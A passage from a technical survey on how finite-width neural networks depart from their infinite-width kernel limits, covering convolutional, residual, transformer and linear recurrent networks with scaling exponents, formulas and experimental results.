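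St-Arnaud and colleagues exclude networks whose depth is comparable to their width, and assume that $L/n$ is practically zero. The first-order formula for critical ReLU networks shows how wide a network must be for this to hold. To keep the standard deviation of a diagonal kernel entry below 10% of its mean, $9L/(4n)$ must be less than 0.01, so the width must exceed 225 times the depth. For the 30 layers in their kernel experiments, that means about 6,750 units per layer.

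## Convolutional networks: scaling with the number of channels

In a convolutional network, the usual choice for images, each value in a hidden layer depends only on a small patch of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. The weights for one patch form a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position (weight sharing). Each filter produces a grid of values called a channel, and the number of channels $C$ plays the role of the width $n$. As $C$ goes to infinity with the image and filter sizes fixed, training again becomes regression with a fixed kernel.

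Finite convolutional networks often beat their infinite-width kernels, while finite fully connected networks rarely do. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) found that the convolutional NTK scored 6% lower than the corresponding finite network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The comparison depends on how the network turns its grids of values into a single output. Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the output layer, while flattening gives each position its own output weight. In the baseline experiments of *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, finite convolutional networks beat their kernels with pooling but not with flattening. However, *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) found that carefully tuned finite networks clearly outperformed their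 infinite-width limit even without pooling.

Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that finite convolutional networks tend to improve as they get wider, yet the infinitely wide network does worse. They calculated how fast the gap should shrink as the number of channels $C$ grows, and then measured it, to find out whether convolutional networks approach their limit differently.

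### A convolution as a sum of dense networks

Andreassen and Dyer extend the cluster rule, which bounds the power of the width in an average over initial weights. Their argument is simplest for a linear network. A convolutional layer with $k\times k$ filters computes, for channel $i$ at position $p$,

$$z_{i,p}=\frac1{\sqrt{k^2C}}\sum_{u}\sum_{j=1}^{C}W_{ij,u}\,x_{j,p+u},$$

where $u$ runs over the $k^2$ offsets within the filter. For any one offset, the sum over $j$ is exactly what a dense (fully connected) layer with weight matrix $W_u$ would compute. Because the rest of the network is linear, the sum over offsets can move all the way to the output. The network is therefore a sum of $k^2$ networks, each with a dense layer in place of the convolution.

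Repeating this for every layer gives $f=\sum_I f_I$, where each $f_I$ is an ordinary dense network. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters produce $9^3=729$ such networks for every position in the last layer. Global average pooling adds one term per position. A skip connection adds the values of an earlier layer to those of a later one. This splits the network in two, one shorter than the other by the number of layers skipped.

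The number of terms may be very large, but it depends only on the depth and on the image and filter sizes, not on $C$. An average of a product of $v$ factors therefore becomes a finite sum of averages over dense networks. These networks can have different depths and share some weights, but a connected piece of a diagram with $v$ factors still contributes at most $C^{1-v/2}$, so the cluster rule holds with $C$ in place of $n$. The kernel's average velocity is of order $1/C$, and so is its average change over a fixed training time if the kernel is an analytic function of time.

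This splitting fails for a nonlinear $\phi$, because $\phi(a+b)$ is not $\phi(a)+\phi(b)$. It isn't needed with a single hidden layer, because each channel has its own independent weights and the kernel is again an average of $C$ independent terms. Andreassen and Dyer proved the rule for deep linear networks and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth $\phi$, but it remains a conjecture for deep nonlinear networks. The conjecture doesn't cover max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, although Andreassen and Dyer included it in their experiments.

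The prefactor depends on the architecture. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer of $C$ channels can apply its filters to $P$ non-overlapping patches of an image. With global average pooling, it reduces to a dense network acting on the average patch, so the relative variance of a diagonal kernel entry at initialization is $1/C$. With flattening, the relative variance is $1/C$ if all the patches are identical, but only $1/(PC)$ if they are orthogonal and equally long, because each channel then averages over $P$ independent values. The relative standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt C$ in both cases. At 100 channels and four patches, it is 10% for identical patches and 5% for orthogonal ones.

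### Exponents before and after training

Andreassen and Dyer tested the rule on networks with one or three hidden layers, using 10 images each of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They averaged the kernel's velocity at initialization over 100 random networks. The fits cover 16 to 2,048 channels for networks with one hidden layer and 16 to 512 for those with three.

They then trained the networks by full-batch gradient descent and measured the average absolute change in the kernel at a step when every network had reached 100% training accuracy. They used only 10 random networks per width for this measurement. The table gives the exponent $a$ from fitting the change to $A/C^a$. The fits cover four widths from 512 to 4,096 channels for networks with one hidden layer, and six widths from 16 to 512 channels for networks with three.

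| Network | Velocity at start: flatten | Average pooling | Skip | Change after training: flatten | Average pooling | Skip | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, tanh | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1 hidden layer, ReLU | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 3 hidden layers, tanh | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| 3 hidden layers, ReLU | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

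At initialization, the exponents lie between 0.96 and 1.08 for both smooth and non-smooth $\phi$. The variance of the initial kernel also fell at close to the predicted rate of $1/C$. *Neural Tangents* (2019) shows that the initial kernel of a much larger architecture, a 28-layer residual network, approaches its infinite-channel limit as either the number of channels or the number of averaged networks grows. The bias was small compared with the scatter, as expected in a wide network.

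After training, the exponents range from 0.71 to 1.15, but much of this spread could be noise rather than a real difference between architectures. If the kernel change varied by half its size from one network to the next, an average over 10 networks would be uncertain by about 16%. The fitted exponent would then be uncertain by about 0.10 with four widths and 0.05 with six, so a difference such as that between 0.84 and 0.92 means little.

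But noise should raise exponents as often as it lowers them, and all eight exponents for one hidden layer are below 1, with an average of 0.86. Small widths may be part of the cause. Andreassen and Dyer show that for the ReLU network with one hidden layer and average pooling, the fitted exponent drifts during training and is closer to 1 when the fit leaves out the narrower networks. They advise using far more than 32 channels. The table's fits for one hidden layer start at 512 channels, though, so small widths alone can't explain the low exponents.

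For ReLU and max pooling, another candidate is the jumps in their slopes. A ReLU unit's slope jumps between 0 and 1 when its weighted sum crosses zero. Each weighted sum moves by about $1/\sqrt C$ during training, so roughly $\sqrt C$ of the $C$ channels cross zero at a given position. Each crossing changes the kernel by about $1/C$, upwards or downwards with roughly equal probability, so together they change it by about $C^{1/4}\cdot C^{-1}=C^{-3/4}$. These changes largely cancel when the kernel is averaged over many networks, but they remain when the *absolute* change in each network's kernel is averaged. Max pooling has similar jumps when the maximum moves to a different position.

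By this count, the exponent for a typical single network with such jumps would eventually be $3/4$. The lowest exponent in the table, 0.71, comes from a network with both ReLU and max pooling. Other results fit this explanation less well. Tanh networks without max pooling have no jumps, yet those with one hidden layer still gave exponents of 0.86 to 0.89, and Lee and colleagues saw a rate closer to $1/n$ in fully connected ReLU networks.

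The exponents above 1 may instead come from a training instability. Andreassen and Dyer found that networks with average pooling can become unstable late in training. In one run with three hidden layers of 128 tanh channels, the kernel jumped after about 250 steps and then oscillated, while the loss spiked. The instability is weaker in wider networks and can be avoided with suitable settings. If some of it remained in the measurements, it would increase the kernel change most in the narrowest networks and so make the fitted exponent too large.

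On balance, the measurements support an exponent near 1 for smooth activations, but they are too coarse to estimate a separate exponent for each architecture. The max-pooling result is the best reason to repeat the experiment with more networks per width.

### A loss gap with either sign

If the output of a finite network is $f=f^{\rm lin}+g/C$ up to smaller terms, where $f^{\rm lin}$ is the linearized network's output, then the gap in the squared test loss is

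$$L(f)-L(f^{\rm lin})\approx\frac1C\sum_a\big(f^{\rm lin}(x_a)-y_a\big)\,g(x_a),$$

summed over the test examples. The finite network does better if $g$ mostly moves the outputs towards the labels, and worse if it moves them away. The exponent comes from counting powers of $C$, which cannot determine this sign. Both factors in the sum also change during training, so the sign can change too.

Andreassen and Dyer observed this $1/C$ scaling in a tanh network with four hidden layers and flattening. They trained it to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 100 training images and 1,000 test images per class, and compared its loss, averaged over 60 runs, with that of the linearized model at the same step. The finite network had the lower test loss after 280 steps. Overfitting set in at around step 2,000, and after 10,000 steps the finite network had the higher test loss. The gap shrank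 as $1/C$ at both times.

Andreassen and Dyer attribute the early advantage to timing rather than a true difference in quality. The two models reach their best accuracy at different times, so a comparison at the finite network's best moment favours the finite network. This also partly explains why finite networks can improve with width but still beat the infinite one. As $C$ grows, a finite network stopped early approaches the kernel predictor *stopped at the same time*. Published comparisons often use the kernel's prediction after unlimited training, when it has overfitted, and the difference between the two stopping times remains at every width.

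### How weight sharing returns at finite width

Novak and colleagues found that, without pooling, a convolutional network has the same infinite-width limit whether or not it shares its weights across positions. This helps explain why convolutional networks in particular beat their limits, which stopping times do not explain, and it may well be the more important reason. Their result concerns the Gaussian process that describes Bayesian training of an infinitely wide network. This process uses the covariance $K$ of the initial outputs where the NTK prediction uses $\Theta$.

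The loss comes from flattening, which gives each position its own random output weight, so all products of different positions cancel in the average of $f(x)f(x')$. The remaining terms compare each patch of one image with the patch at the same position in the other, and they don't depend on whether other positions use the same filter. Andreassen and Dyer's formula for the average NTK of a network with one hidden layer and flattening also contains only same-position comparisons. A network with average pooling uses one output weight for all positions of a channel, so its kernel keeps the comparisons between different positions.

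Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, show that weight sharing reappears in the first correction. They add random noise and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) to gradient descent, which makes the time-averaged output converge to the Gaussian-process prediction as the width grows. The leading correction is of order $1/C$ and depends on the fourth moments of the initial outputs. These moments contain averages such as

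$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(w_p\cdot x_p)^2\,\phi(w_q\cdot x_q)^2\big]$$

for patches $x_p$ and $x_q$ at two different positions. If the positions share a filter, $w_p=w_q$ and the two factors are correlated. If each position has its own filter, they are independent. A finite network can therefore relate a pattern in one corner of an image to the same pattern in another, although its infinite-width limit cannot.

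Their measurements give a second exponent for channels. They trained a network with six convolutional layers, two dense layers and flattening on CIFAR-10. As the number of channels $C$ grew, the mean squared difference between the network's average outputs and the Gaussian-process prediction approached a slope of $-2$ on logarithmic axes, so the prediction gap itself fell as $1/C$. The finite network also had a lower test loss than the Gaussian process, and its loss approached the Gaussian process's as channels were added. This fits the proposed explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause because it did not include a network without weight sharing.

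Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, describe the effect more explicitly for one hidden layer. They let the number of training examples $m$ and the number of channels $C$ grow together, again for Bayesian training. The network then predicts with an effective kernel proportional to

$$\sum_{p,q}Q_{pq}\,K_{pq}(x,x'),$$

where $K_{pq}$ compares patch $p$ of one image with patch $q$ of the other. At infinite width with fixed data, $Q$ is the identity matrix, so only same-position comparisons count. At finite width, the training data change the entries of $Q$ by an amount of order $m/C$, and comparisons that help to predict the labels gain weight.

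In the same limit, the data can only multiply a fully connected network's whole kernel by a single number, which has the same effect as changing the variance assumed for the output weights. An infinitely wide fully connected network with the best choice of that variance therefore does at least as well as any finite one. A network with local patches but no weight sharing can reweight only the same-position comparisons, so its flexibility is between that of fully connected and convolutional networks.

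To test this, Aiudi and colleagues trained networks on 500 grayscale CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. As the fully connected network became wider, its test loss fell steadily towards the infinite-width value. The convolutional networks had their lowest test loss at around 50 filters, and with more filters the loss rose towards its infinite-width value. The theory rests partly on an informal Gaussian approximation, and the experiment used a setting chosen to suppress the variance of the predictions. Still, the theory gives a concrete reason why the sign of the loss gap depends on the architecture but the exponent does not.

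### Depth and channels together

All these results keep the depth fixed. In critical fully connected networks, the dispersion of the initial kernel depends on the ratio $L/n$, which suggests $L/C$ as the corresponding ratio for convolutional networks. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) tested this numerically in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*. They used tanh networks with global average pooling, 16 to 256 channels and 2 to 32 convolutional layers, so $L/C$ ranged from less than 0.01 to 2. They set the variance of the initial biases to 1 and compared weight variances $\sigma_w^2$ of 1 (ordered), 3.44 (critical) and 5 (chaotic).

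They measured kernel dispersion by $D_0$, the ratio of a diagonal kernel entry's second moment to its squared mean, minus 1. They estimated it from 1,000 random networks for each of 16 images. At critical initialization, the curves for different $C$ roughly coincided when plotted against $L/C$, as long as $L$ and $C$ were large enough. In the chaotic case, $D_0$ also grew with $L/C$, but the curves for different $C$ did not coincide. In the ordered case, $D_0$ stayed small and depended little on $L/C$, as expected if only the last few layers contribute to the kernel, as they do in ordered ReLU networks.

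For comparison, Matveev and colleagues ran fully connected networks with $9C$ units per layer, so each unit received as many inputs as a unit behind a 3 by 3 filter with $C$ channels. The dispersion of these networks depended only on the depth-to-width ratio in both the chaotic and critical cases. In the chaotic case, therefore, only the convolutional networks had separate curves. Their dispersion also grew more slowly in that case, and no theory yet predicts this behavior.

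They then trained the networks to distinguish airplanes from frogs, using 2,048 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Each network's initial output was subtracted throughout. Training stopped at a mean squared error of 0.1 or after 100,000 steps, with three random initializations per configuration. To measure how the kernel matrix changed between initialization and the final step $T$, they used its *rotation*,

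$$R_T=1-\frac{\langle\hat\Theta_T,\hat\Theta_0\rangle}{\|\hat\Theta_T\|\,\|\hat\Theta_0\|},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. Rotation is zero if training merely multiplies the kernel by a constant. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) argues for such a measure because rescaling the kernel has the same effect as changing the learning rate. The constant also cancels from the final prediction $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$.

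If the part of the kernel change that isn't a rescaling has relative size $\varepsilon$, then the rotation is $R_T\approx\varepsilon^2/2$. A kernel change of order $1/C$ therefore corresponds to a rotation of order $1/C^2$, so the exponent for rotation is twice the exponent for the kernel change.

Rotation generally increased with $L/C$ in all three cases, including the ordered one. With 256 channels and ordered initialization, rotation grew tenfold with depth while the dispersion barely changed. A kernel that is nearly deterministic at initialization can therefore still change substantially during training, as Seleznova and Kutyniok had found for fully connected networks. Part of the increase may come from slow training, since deep ordered networks need many steps to reach the target error and the kernel changes throughout.

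At critical initialization, the rotation curves for different $C$ separated, although the initial dispersion curves had coincided. The rotation curves lay closer together in the chaotic case, which Matveev and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence that $L/C$ governs rotation there. However, $L/C$ did not capture the initial dispersion in that case. Matveev and colleagues studied one family of networks and one two-class task, and they note that curves coinciding at these sizes do not establish a limit as $L$ and $C$ grow together.

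Convolutional networks differed most clearly from fully connected networks at small $L/C$, where one would expect the kernel approximation to work best. Their kernels rotated substantially more than those of the matched fully connected networks. The total relative change in the convolutional kernels, $\|\hat\Theta_T-\hat\Theta_0\|/\|\hat\Theta_0\|$, was of order 1, although most of it was a rescaling. In critical and chaotic fully connected networks, the total change became small as the ratio decreased.

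Pooling could be responsible for much of the extra rotation, since the convolutional networks had it and the fully connected ones did not. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* reports that pooling multiplies the kernel's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) by the number of pixels. Some patterns in the labels then take very long to learn, which increases the prefactor of the kernel change in Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula. Consistent with this, the convolutional networks with the smallest $L/C$ needed the most training steps. Repeating the comparison with flattening in place of pooling would show how much of the extra rotation comes from the convolutions.

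## Residual and recurrent networks: different laws for depth and width

In a plain deep network, each layer's output replaces its input, and at critical initialization the kernel dispersion depends on the ratio $L/n$. A residual network (ResNet) adds each layer's output to its input instead, and a recurrent network applies the same layer again and again. A suitably scaled ResNet can stay close to its infinite-width description at initialization even when it is as deep as it is wide, but a recurrent network can diverge from its infinite-width description after only about $\sqrt n$ steps.

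### How scaled branches keep the noise small

Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, study a randomly initialized ResNet of width $n$ and depth $L$,

$$Y_\ell=Y_{\ell-1}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\,W_\ell\,\phi(Y_{\ell-1}),$$

where $\phi$ is ReLU, the entries of $W_\ell$ are independent Gaussians of variance $1/n$, and there are no biases. The second term is the residual branch. Its factor $1/\sqrt L$ makes each branch smaller as the network gets deeper.

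The squared length of the signal shows what this factor does. Write $Y$ for $Y_{\ell-1}$ and $g$ for $W_\ell\,\phi(Y)$. Then

$$\frac{\|Y_\ell\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}=1+\frac{2}{\sqrt L}\,\frac{Y\cdot g}{\|Y\|^2}+\frac1L\,\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

ReLU keeps about half of the squared length, so the last term is about $1/(2L)$. Over $L$ layers the squared length grows by a factor of $(1+\frac1{2L})^L$, which tends to $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$. The middle term has mean zero and variance $2/(nL)$, so $L$ such terms contribute only $2/n$ to the variance of the logarithm. The last term also fluctuates, because the share of the signal that passes through ReLU is not exactly one half. These deviations persist from layer to layer, but each has a weight of $1/L$, so together they add at most about $3/(4n)$ to this variance.

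The total is below $3/n$ at any depth, compared with $5L/n$ in a plain ReLU network. With 500 layers of 500 units, the total is less than 0.006 instead of 5.

Skip connections alone do not achieve this. Without the factor $1/\sqrt L$, each layer multiplies the average squared length by 1.5 and adds noise of order $1/n$, so the signal explodes and the ratio $L/n$ reappears. Hayou and Yang point out that $1/\sqrt L$ is the only power of $L$ that works at initialization. The signal still explodes if the branches are scaled down less, and the branches vanish if they are scaled down more, which leaves the covariance of the inputs unchanged.

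### Width and depth in either order

Let $t$ be the fraction of the layers that the signal has passed through. Hayou and Yang prove that the value of a single unit at depth $t$ approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $e^{t/2}\|a\|^2/d$, where $a$ is the input and $d$ its number of components. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions is at most

$$C\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\right).$$

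A second theorem gives a bound of the same form for the root-mean-square error of the covariance $Y(a)\cdot Y(b)/n$ between the signals of two inputs. In both theorems $C$ depends on the inputs but not on $n$ or $L$. The limit is therefore the same whether the width goes to infinity first, the depth does, or both do at once. In a plain network the order matters, because the last layer's units become Gaussian if the width goes to infinity first but have heavy tails if $L/n$ stays fixed while both grow.

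The limiting covariance follows a differential equation in $t$. For the correlation $c$ between two inputs it simplifies to

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{f(c)-c}2,\qquad f(c)=\frac1\pi\Big(c\arcsin c+\sqrt{1-c^2}\Big)+\frac c2 .$$

In the scaled ResNet, two orthogonal inputs start at correlation $c=0$ and reach only about $c=0.14$ at the last layer, however many layers there are. In a plain ReLU network, the correlation tends to 1 as depth grows, which makes the deep NTK degenerate.

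These rates cover only part of the fixed-kernel description. The limiting covariance is $K$ in the infinite-width predictor, the covariance of the initial function, but neither theorem involves the NTK. A similar law for kernel dispersion is plausible because gradients travel back through factors of the same form as the forward signal, but it would still need a proof. Hayou and Yang state that their technique cannot be used to draw conclusions about training.

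They drew 10,000 random networks for each combination of width and depth from 5, 50 and 500, and plotted the value of one unit in the last layer. The histograms moved closer to the predicted Gaussian as the networks grew, including when width and depth were both 500. For a plain network of that shape, the distribution had heavy tails, but with 500 layers of 10,000 units it looked nearly Gaussian. For the covariance, they tested widths and depths up to 5,000, with 100 networks per combination, and again found a good match with the prediction in wide networks.

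Width mattered more than depth in these comparisons. Hayou and Yang suggest that the $1/\sqrt L$ term has a much smaller constant than the $1/\sqrt n$ term. In their example of an infinitely wide network, the variance at the last layer is $(1+\frac1{2L})^L$ times the input's, which is 2.3% below its limit at 5 layers and 0.25% below at 50. Ten times the depth reduces this error almost tenfold, so at least for the variance, the depth error falls as $1/L$ and the $1/\sqrt L$ in the bound is loose.

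### Depth times block width as the effective width

The ResNets that people train usually have two widths. The embedding dimension $D$ is the length of the vector $h$ that passes along the skip connections, and the block width $M$ is the number of hidden units inside each residual branch. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, analyses the training of such networks in the form

$$h^\ell=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1{LM}\sum_{j=1}^M\psi\big(h^{\ell-1},z^{j,\ell}\big),$$

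where $z^{j,\ell}$ are the weights of unit $j$ in block $\ell$ and $\psi$ is the vector that this unit adds. The branches now shrink as $1/L$, faster than in Hayou and Yang's network. For the usual centred initialization, the untrained branches therefore nearly cancel and the first forward pass does almost nothing. Training then moves the units in coordinated directions, and their contributions add up.

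As $L$ grows, the sum over blocks turns into a differential equation, which Chizat calls the Neural Mean ODE:

$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\mathbb E\big[\psi(h,Z(s))\big],$$

where $s$ runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output and $Z(s)$ is a random unit at that depth. For a fixed embedding dimension and a fixed number of gradient steps, the gap between the trained ResNet and this limit is, with high probability, at most of order

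$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The first term is the usual error from solving a differential equation in $L$ discrete steps. The second is a sampling error. Each block adds only $1/L$ times the average of its $M$ units, so $h$ barely changes over a short stretch of blocks, and the units in that stretch act as samples from almost the same distribution. The final state depends on an average over all $LM$ units, so $LM$ acts as the effective width. Even a network with one unit per block converges if it is deep enough. Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, with $1/L$ as the learning rate and $M$ as the batch size. The noise averages out over many small steps as well as it does over fewer steps with large batches.

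The argument relies on the units staying nearly independent during training. They do so for any fixed number of steps, because each unit influences the others only through averages over many units.

Chizat checked the rate on a small problem with 10 training examples, $D=10$ and tanh units, using a network with $L=M=1000$ as a stand-in for the limit. After 100 gradient steps, when the training loss was close to zero, the root-mean-square output gap agreed well with $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. A network with 100 blocks of one unit has the same effective width as one with 10 blocks of 10 units but takes finer steps, so the formula gives it a smaller gap, 0.024 compared with 0.037.

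The Neural Mean ODE is a feature-learning limit. Individual weights move by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows, so these rates do not measure a gap to the NTK. Widening alone does not close the gap to the Neural Mean ODE, because the $1/L$ term remains at any width.

Multiplying the branches by a large factor $\alpha$, with a matching change in the learning rate, brings the network closer to kernel behaviour. The weights then move by only about $1/\alpha$, and each block becomes linear in its own weights. Chizat proves a bound of order

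$$\frac1\alpha+\frac1L+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{LM}}$$

on the distance to the corresponding limit. A larger $\alpha$ improves the linear approximation but amplifies the initial noise. Setting the constants to 1, the best compromise is $\alpha=(LM)^{1/4}$, which leaves an error of about $2(LM)^{-1/4}$ besides the $1/L$: with $LM=10{,}000$, about 0.2 instead of 0.01. This is still not the NTK limit. The blocks are linear in their weights, but a block's output passes through all later blocks, so the network as a whole is not. Chizat therefore distinguishes this "lazy ODE" regime from the kernel regime.

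### The cost of a large embedding

The bound $1/L+1/\sqrt{LM}$ treats $D$ as a constant. For blocks that are small networks with one hidden layer, Chizat shows that the hidden states approach their limit at the rate

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}.$$

The extra $\sqrt D$ comes from the initial weights. For the network to keep learning features as $D$ grows without losing the diversity of its units, the weights that carry a unit's value back into the embedding must start with entries of size about $\sqrt D$. An average of $LM$ such random entries is of order $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. Chizat trained 2,100 networks with $L$ and $M$ up to 200 and $D$ up to 100, and found very good agreement with this rate as long as $D/(LM)$ was not large.

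The theorem requires clipped gradients and an embedding dimension $D$ at most proportional to the block width. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) then lets $D$ go to infinity too, which adds $1/\sqrt D$ to the error. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) drops the clipping and replaces the condition on the block width with the weaker condition that $D$ is much smaller than $LM$, up to logarithms. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the complete argument for this step from a single prompt. The second paper also describes the limit more simply, as ordinary gradient descent on a differential equation whose initial weights are Gaussian, and it is again a feature-learning limit.

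In many practical designs $M$ and $D$ grow together. Then $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ is of order $1/\sqrt L$, so the sampling error in the hidden states shrinks with depth but not with width. This is almost the reverse of a plain network, where extra depth takes the network further from its limit.

### Outputs converge faster than hidden states

In experiments, Chaintron and colleagues noticed that the outputs converged faster than the hidden states, and they conjectured a rate. In November 2026, Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, proved the upper bound for a fixed embedding dimension. With Gaussian initial weights, and up to a logarithm of the number of training steps and the failure probability, the output gap is at most of order

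$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}+\frac{D}{LM}.$$

This is because an output depends on the hidden state along one direction. The sampling error in $h$ has $D$ nearly independent entries of size $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. Averaging these entries with fixed weights of order 1 divides their size by $\sqrt D$, leaving $1/\sqrt{LM}$. The term $D/(LM)$ is the square of the hidden-state error and comes from nonlinear effects that this averaging does not include.

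Training makes the proof harder because errors in the hidden states at one step change the weights at the next. Gibson and Reisinger show that, to leading order, past errors affect later steps only through their projections onto a small family of directions: the limiting network's hidden states, its backward signals and its output directions. Controlling the error along these directions is therefore enough. They separate a block's weights from the signal that trained them by comparing the network with a copy without that block.

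The table sets all constants to 1, so its entries are useful for comparing shapes but are not predictions for real networks.

| Blocks L | Block width M | Embedding D | Hidden-state bound | Output bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.0066 |

Quadrupling both widths changes almost nothing. Quadrupling only the block width improves the outputs, but adding the same number of units as depth improves them about twice as much.

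The limit in this table has the same embedding dimension as the network. Comparing with an infinite embedding dimension adds a $1/\sqrt D$ term to the error, and the best network shape must balance the error terms. With $P$ parameters in total, Gibson and Reisinger calculate a best possible error of order $P^{-1/5}$ for the output and $P^{-1/6}$ for the hidden states. Halving the error would take 32 times as many parameters for the output and 64 times as many for the hidden states.

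The proof covers convex losses, smooth activations and a fixed number of steps of gradient descent with partial clipping. It also restricts how large $D$ can be relative to $M$ and $L$. The distance between outputs depends on the loss, and for the mean squared error it is the root-mean-square difference. Like Chizat's rate, this one describes the approach to a feature-learning limit, not the prediction gap to the infinite-width kernel predictor.

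### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are ResNets that include attention blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input, and the number of heads $H$ plays the role of the block width $M$. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, prove a rate of

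$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{L^{1/3}\sqrt H}$$

for the hidden states of a transformer made only of attention blocks, after a fixed number of steps with the common training method AdamW. An earlier bound that they cite, by Gao and colleagues (2024), has $\sqrt{\log(L+1)/H}$ as its second term, so it requires many heads per block however deep the network is.

The new bound holds for all inputs up to a given size at once, including inputs outside the training data, and does not depend on the number of positions in the input. However, its rate is slower than $1/\sqrt{LH}$ because the second term is larger by a factor of $L^{1/6}$, which is 2 at 64 layers. Gibson and Reisinger hope to eliminate this difference. The limit again involves feature learning, with branches that shrink as $1/L$, so the rate does not describe the distance between a transformer and its NTK prediction.

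### Why one reused matrix matters after √n steps

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates its hidden state with the same weights at every step. In *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, Seleznova (2026) analyses the signal energy of linear recurrent networks at initialization. Without new inputs, the state after $t$ steps is $W^tx$, where $W$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of independent complex Gaussian entries with variance $1/n$. Complex weights are common in modern linear recurrent models. The signal energy is the average of $\|W^tx\|^2/n$ for an input $x$ whose components are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

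At infinite width the energy is 1 at every fixed step. It is also exactly 1 at any finite width if each step uses a fresh random matrix. Two steps are enough to see what changes when the matrix is the same. The energy is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{a,b,b',c}\mathbb E\big[\overline{W_{ab}W_{bc}}\;W_{ab'}W_{b'c}\big].$$

For complex Gaussian entries, each conjugated factor must pair with an unconjugated factor that has the same indices. Pairing first steps with first steps and second steps with second steps requires $b=b'$. That leaves $n^3$ terms of size $1/n^2$, and dividing by $n$ gives 1. Since both steps use the same matrix, each first step can also pair with a second step. All the indices must then be equal, which leaves only $n$ terms, and they contribute $1/n^2$ after the same division by $n$. The energy after two steps is therefore $1+1/n^2$.

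A longer recurrence allows many more of these crossed pairings. Seleznova counts them all and obtains the exact formula

$$Q_{n,t}=\frac{n}{(t+1)(t+2)}\left[\prod_{j=0}^{t+1}\Big(1+\frac jn\Big)-\prod_{j=0}^{t+1}\Big(1-\frac jn\Big)\right].$$

Expanding it in powers of $1/n$ gives

$$Q_{n,t}=1+\frac1{n^2}\binom{t+2}{4}+\dots\approx1+\frac1{24}\Big(\frac{t^2}{n}\Big)^2.$$

The expansion parameter is $t^2/n$, compared with $L/n$ for a plain network, because any two steps can pair and the number of pairs grows as $t^2$. The correction is negligible while $t$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$ and substantial once $t$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt n$. If $t=c\sqrt n$, the energy tends to $(2/c^2)\sinh(c^2/2)$ as $n$ goes to infinity.

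The scale $\sqrt n$ is 10 steps for $n=100$ and 100 steps for $n=10{,}000$. The table lists values of the exact formula at multiples of $\sqrt n$.

| t/√n | Energy at n = 100 | Energy at n = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 (10 steps) | 1.04 (100 steps) | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.86 (20 steps) | 1.82 (200 steps) | 1.81 |
| 3 | 9.15 (30 steps) | 9.90 (300 steps) | 10.0 |
| 4 | 118 (40 steps) | 177 (400 steps) | 186 |

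Making the recurrent network a hundred times wider allows only ten times as many steps, whereas the critical depth of a plain network is of order $n$ and would grow a hundredfold. The kind of error also differs. Finite width makes the energy of a deep plain network vary between random draws but leaves its average at 1. In the recurrence, the average itself is wrong, so averaging over many networks would not correct it.

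Seleznova credits Bar and colleagues (2025) with the first proof that signals in linear recurrences explode when $t$ is much larger than $\sqrt n$. Their argument gives only a rough lower bound on the signal, so it does not show where the infinite-width description stops being accurate. The exact formula shows this for complex weights. For real Gaussian weights, Seleznova proves that the energy is at least as large, so the explosion occurs there too. Simulations with 100,000 samples matched the complex formula and showed larger energies for real weights.

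None of this appears in the infinite-width limit, because at a fixed number of steps the limit is the same whether the matrices are reused or independent. Similarly, weight sharing in convolutional networks without pooling has no effect in the limit.

### Nonlinear recurrences and the missing step to training

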